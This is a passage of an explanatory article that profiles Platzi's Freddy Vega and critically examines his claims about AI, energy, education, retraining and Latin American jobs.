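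Producing courses quickly is useful when a company's procedures change often, but the courses can still be wrong. If the client skips the upload in step 3, the system uses whatever information it already has about the company. That may be enough for a general introduction, but it is a poor basis for teaching a safety procedure, and someone at the client would still have to check the result. Vega says Platzi trained the system on the behaviour of its seven million students. That data could help the system divide up a lesson or identify where learners give up, but it would not show how a particular factory works. Platzi does not seem to have published any test of whether employees do their jobs better after this training.

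Platzi still teaches individuals. In July 2026, it bought the technology behind Leap, a service for practising spoken English developed by the online coding school Microverse. El Financiero reported that students would practise one to one with real people, while AI analysed their pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. But the description at the top of Platzi's Y Combinator entry is now entirely about corporate training, and the Spanish-language school is mentioned only in Vega's short biography further down.

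### Van Der Henst's role

Van Der Henst has become much less visible at Platzi. Foundation Capital thanked both men after the Series B, but the Y Combinator directory now lists only Vega as an active founder. Platzi's 2025 company summary calls Vega "Founder and CEO" and does not mention Van Der Henst. He has probably stepped back from running the company, but neither he nor Platzi seems to have announced it, so it is unclear when this happened or whether he still owns shares.

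## What Vega says about AI and work

Vega is now Platzi's public face, and he talks mainly about AI. He used to talk about the web, which he and Van Der Henst covered on their live show, and later about Latin America's shortage of technology workers. In *Talento digital para la transformación* (2018), his slides for the Peruvian business conference CADE Digital, Vega put that shortage at 1.5 million vacant jobs a year. He also claimed that 150 million of the region's 640 million people were looking for professional training, while only 20 million had a university education.

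AI became his main theme in 2023, when he told Contxto that it was causing a historic disruption. He said that if all of a company's employees learned about AI and discussed how to apply it to the business, "we would probably be able to multiply" the GDP of all Latin America. He gave no timescale, and the region's economy has recently grown by around 2 per cent a year. At that pace even doubling would take about 35 years, so the remark sounds more like enthusiasm than a forecast.

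He has since spoken about AI at larger events, including the IFE Conference on educational innovation, which the Mexican university Tec de Monterrey held from 28 to 30 January 2025, and Platzi Conf Colombia in September 2026. A headline in Semana's sponsored section put attendance at the 2025 Platzi Conf above 70,000, though that may include people who watched online.

### Expert knowledge for almost nothing

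At Platzi Conf Colombia, Vega compared AI to winning the lottery. According to Duran San Juan, Vega's reasoning was that AI models compress expert knowledge and make it available to everyone practically free. Large companies, universities and governments used to have most of that knowledge to themselves. Vega argued that now that everyone can use it, people and countries have lost their usual excuses for not starting projects.

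The lottery comparison leaves out that everybody wins at the same time. That makes no difference to a patient far from a doctor who can now get a good answer to a medical question, but it matters a great deal to someone who sells expertise for a living, because customers can get some of it elsewhere for almost nothing. Public services therefore stand to gain more from the change Vega describes than some of the workers he advises.

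Vega wants Latin American countries to apply AI to health, education, justice, infrastructure and public services, and sees no need for them to replicate the models of the United States or China. The economic case is strong, because training a leading model costs an enormous amount and the model soon becomes outdated, while a court that wants help sorting case files can pay to use an existing one.

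The main argument against relying on foreign models is that their owners can raise prices or withdraw access. A government may also not want to send medical or court records abroad, and models trained mostly on foreign text may know little about local law or indigenous languages.

The developers of Latam-GPT, a model made by and for Latin America, started from Llama 3.1, a model by the US company Meta, according to an April 2026 headline and summary on the same page as Convergencia Latina's *IMF warns AI demands greater, more reliable energy resources* (2025). Meta lets others download and modify Llama, so a government can run such a model on its own machines. But Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and was well behind the best models by April 2026. This supports Vega's view that the region would struggle to compete by building models, although adapting one for local use may still be worthwhile.

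The institutions may be the harder part. A hospital with paper records can't get much from a model, however cheap it is. Vega seems to recognise this, because he also told the conference that modernising institutions and expanding what the state can do should be priorities.

### Energy as a precondition

Vega told the same audience that without energy there is no AI, no data centres and no computing. He thinks Latin America should take advantage of its energy and natural resources.

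Electricity demand from AI is growing. The International Monetary Fund warned that AI data centres would use as much electricity as India by 2030, and that prices could rise if governments did not adapt their policies, according to Convergencia Latina. The regional energy organisation OLADE expects AI to use more than 120 terawatt-hours a year in Latin America and the Caribbean by 2035, or 5 per cent of the region's electricity, according to Factor Energético's *La inteligencia artificial consumirá el 5% de la electricidad en América Latina*.

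OLADE starts from a rough estimate that the region's 455 data centres used about 23 terawatt-hours, or 1.6 per cent of the region's electricity in 2023. It assumed that each used 50 gigawatt-hours, the average for the 7,000 data centres worldwide, which together use 350 terawatt-hours. Most of the world's largest data centres are elsewhere, so the true figure was probably lower. The percentages also imply that the region's total electricity use will grow by about 70 per cent by 2035, so data centres would have to compete with many other new users for power.

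Hosting data centres requires energy, but improving public services, as Vega wants to do, depends on it much less. A clinic in Bogotá needs only an internet connection and power for its own computers to use a model that runs in Virginia. Hosting data centres locally could bring investment, tax revenue and more control over data, but it would not create many careers, because they need few permanent staff once built.

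### Why teachers should hurry

In Monterrey, Vega told educators that they should be desperately "running" to understand how to get the most out of AI. According to Tec de Monterrey's *5 maneras en que la IA transformará la educación*, he complained that people used it as a chatbot to summarise texts they did not want to read or to write ones they did not want to write. He said that AI could also analyse data, that certain techniques made its results more predictable, and that people learn from experience what not to use a technology for.

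Vega's main argument was that an AI tutor can give students individual attention. It can repeat an explanation as often as a student needs, which a teacher with a full class can't do, and let each student move at their own pace. Vega also expected AI to adapt tests to the individual and to help students make things instead of only absorbing information. He thought it would reach people with little access to higher education, because even the most advanced models would eventually run on phones. Phones may well come to run models as good as today's best, but it is doubtful that they will run the best models of the day, which keep growing.

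Vega added that reading, writing and mathematics would remain essential, and that AI could reinforce them. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about how people use it. A student who has AI write every essay gets less practice at writing, so whether AI reinforces the skill depends largely on the tasks teachers set. It makes sense for teachers to learn the tools quickly, but bringing them into classrooms quickly is riskier where nobody has worked out which exercises students should do without AI.

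He has more experience with teaching programming. Video Highlight's *Cómo AI cambió la forma de aprender a programar* is a machine-made summary of a Platzi video in which Vega discusses the subject. The video is probably from November 2024, because its description advertises a Black Friday sale ending on the 29th, the date of Black Friday that year. According to the summary, beginners used to lose hours to syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and often became discouraged. AI finds the error in seconds and explains it, so a course can spend more time on logic and problem-solving. The summary also says that teachers find it harder to tell what a student who relies on AI understands.

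### From "code pays better than crime" to graduates without jobs

In his 2022 interview with Infobae, Vega described programming as a nearly certain way out of poverty. He said that code pays better than crime, and that people in a poor neighbourhood who saw friends earning $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a month from coding would try to learn it too. He said the main obstacle was disbelief. When Platzi described the pay, free computers and flexible hours at technology startups, people usually replied that it had to be a scam. He called the region's success "inevitable" because the work was so much better and required only that people never stop studying.

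He still recommended the profession in the video from around November 2024. Its description calls programming the best-paid career in the technology industry, and Video Highlight's summary says that AI multiplies what people can do instead of replacing them. At the end of 2025, he and Van Der Henst discussed whether front-end development, building the part of a website that visitors see, still existed as they had known it. Both had taught this kind of work for much of their careers. Van Der Henst described the conversation on his blog, but his description does not attribute an answer to either man.

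In July 2026, Vega told Gonzales that more people than ever were finishing five years of university and failing to find a job. He said this was happening in every industry, even ones that had always seemed safe, such as software development. A record number of jobless graduates is weak evidence of a worse job market on its own, because the number also rises when more people go to university. But Vega probably would not have used software as an example of an unsafe career in 2022.

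The change is narrower than it first appears, because in 2026 Vega was criticising university degrees, not the skill of programming. The headline of the same interview quotes him as saying that people go out to work or start a company after one or two years of study. It isn't clear why they should do better than graduates. If employers want fewer beginners, both groups are competing for the same few jobs. A short course is quicker and cheaper, and it can teach newer tools, but an employer choosing between two beginners may still prefer the one with the degree.

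Vega has also changed his view of natural resources, at least in emphasis. In 2022 he rejected oil, coal and metals as bases for lasting growth and called human talent "our only renewable resource". In 2026 he listed energy and natural resources among the region's advantages, no longer singling out talent. The two positions are compatible if the region uses its energy for computing instead of exporting it as another raw material.

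His regional strategy has changed less. In 2022 he said that countries have to find their own path, as Taiwan did with microchips and Singapore with finance, and that they do not grow by trying to catch up with others. His advice not to copy American or Chinese models follows the same reasoning.

Vega's advice to workers hardly changed between 2022 and 2026, but what they are supposed to learn did. In 2022 he said their only option was to never stop learning, and in 2026 he said the real risk was to do nothing. In the 2022 interview he also said that the best-paid jobs depended on moving information between several programs, which more than 60 or 70 per cent of humanity could not do. AI agents can now do much of that work. Vega can still tell workers to keep learning because the advice doesn't specify a skill, which also makes it hard to prove wrong.

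Vega has an obvious commercial interest in this advice, since people who keep learning have a reason to keep subscribing, and companies worried about AI are the market for Platzi's new training product. He raised the problem himself in 2022, when Infobae asked how professionals could avoid being left behind. He laughed that he seemed to be "doing a commercial" and that this was why people did not believe him, then gave the advice anyway, without resolving the conflict. But one of his favourite points about AI, that expert knowledge is almost free, is awkward for Platzi. If it is true, a school would have to sell something else, such as structure, practice or a certificate that employers trust.

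### Is education a guaranteed investment?

In the July 2026 interview with Gonzales, Vega said education "guarantees" a lifelong return but, by the reporter's account, also ruled out any absolute guarantee. The two statements are compatible only if "guarantees" means something like "usually brings". His own example of graduates who have no job after five years at university rules out the literal meaning.

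"For life" is also hard to reconcile with Vega's 2022 remark to Infobae that the things people learned when young would not help them grow. If skills lose their value that quickly, one period of study cannot bring returns for a lifetime. People would have to keep studying to get those returns, and each round takes more time and money.

By Platzi's own figures, some students benefit greatly from its courses and others benefit little. In his 2018 slides, Vega claimed that 74 per cent of students had a better salary or job a year after studying at Platzi, which leaves about a quarter with neither, and that income rose by 52 per cent on average. In Platzi's report for 2025, one in five students had improved their professional position. The two surveys probably asked different questions of different groups, so they do not prove that the benefits fell sharply, but in both, studying at Platzi was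 far from guaranteed to improve a student's career.

The average rise of 52 per cent is also much more modest than Platzi's later claim that 70 per cent of graduates double their income within a year. If both figures described the same group, the other 30 per cent would have to lose about 60 per cent of their income on average. That is not believable, so either the results improved greatly after 2018 or the two claims cover different people.

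A more defensible version is that education pays on average and that nobody can take it away as they can a house or a business, although employers can stop paying for it.

### Does retraining protect workers?

For years, the case for retraining in Latin America rested on unfilled jobs. The organisers' description of Vega's Monterrey talk, Tec de Monterrey's *El Desafío de Nuestra Generación*, cites a forecast of more than a million unfilled technology jobs by 2025. Neither this forecast nor the one in Vega's 2018 slides, of 1.5 million a year, comes with a method. A beginner could learn little even from an accurate total, because companies can be short of experienced engineers while turning away people looking for a first job.

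Beginners seem to be the ones struggling to find work. Inversor Latam's *Cómo ganar experiencia en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites a Stanford study reporting an 11 per cent fall in young people's employment in areas open to automation. AI is a plausible cause, since junior employees often do the routine tasks that it does well. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also reduced hiring in technology, so AI may not account for the whole fall.

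The Stanford result may not fully apply to Latin America, where lower wages give local companies less reason to replace a junior employee with AI. But the salaries of $3,000 or $5,000 a month that Vega talked about in 2022 are typical of remote work for foreign companies, and applicants for those jobs face the same competition from AI as young Americans do.

A course can't easily solve this problem. Beginners used to gain experience by doing simple work under supervision, and if companies automate that work, newly trained people have nowhere to start. Inversor Latam concludes that companies and graduates must rethink early training and give priority to independent judgement. People usually develop that judgement by making decisions and seeing what happens, so simulations and real projects are likely to help more than additional lessons.

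Software developers believe in retraining. According to the World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026), 65 per cent worry about falling behind without self-directed learning, and a third rank AI among their top learning priorities for 2026. One engineer said that AI had taken him from junior to nearly senior level in JavaScript in two months. The survey does not show whether developers who retrain keep their jobs. The engineer's story could be used to argue for or against retraining, because if two months with AI can replace years of practice, many other people can do the same and the skill becomes less scarce.

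Vega's reasoning also raises a problem for his advice. In 2022 he told Infobae that technology advances exponentially while people adapt linearly. Taken literally, this means that even a person who never stops learning falls further behind every year. Vega accepted that people would always be "sailing against the current" and would never know everything. That answer was reasonable when new technology was mostly software that people had to learn to operate, but it is less reassuring when the software can do the job itself.

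He also doubts that many people can follow the advice. In January 2026, on the podcast *Dinstinto*, he argued that only 17 per cent of adults have the self-determination to achieve something. The source of the number is unclear. If it is even roughly right, advice to keep studying on their own would leave most workers exposed, and they would need employers or governments to organise the training and give them time for it.

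Retraining is probably still worthwhile for an individual, particularly someone with experience who can use AI to do more of a job they already understand. It protects beginners as a group much less, because better training does not by itself create more junior jobs. The best test would be to follow similar workers who did and did not retrain, and see who was still employed a few years later.

### AI safety and regulation

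The AI risks Vega talks about are economic, mainly that people and countries will be left behind. In Monterrey, for example, he said that a lack of technology education prolongs Latin America's inequalities, Tec de Monterrey reported. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophic accidents, misuse or loss of control over AI systems, or to have taken a position on any AI law.

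The closest Vega has come to discussing AI regulation is a 2022 comment about Uber. He told Infobae that people will inevitably adopt a product that is ten times better than what came before, and that opponents had tried to stop Uber with laws and protests but never succeeded. This suggests that he doubts laws can stop a popular technology, but it does not show that he opposes regulating AI, since he was talking about a taxi service before ChatGPT was released.

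Uber is also a less clear example than he suggested, because the law changed how the company operated even though it did not get rid of it. Uber left Colombia for about three weeks in February 2020 after a ruling by the competition regulator, then returned under a new legal arrangement in which passengers rented the car with a driver.
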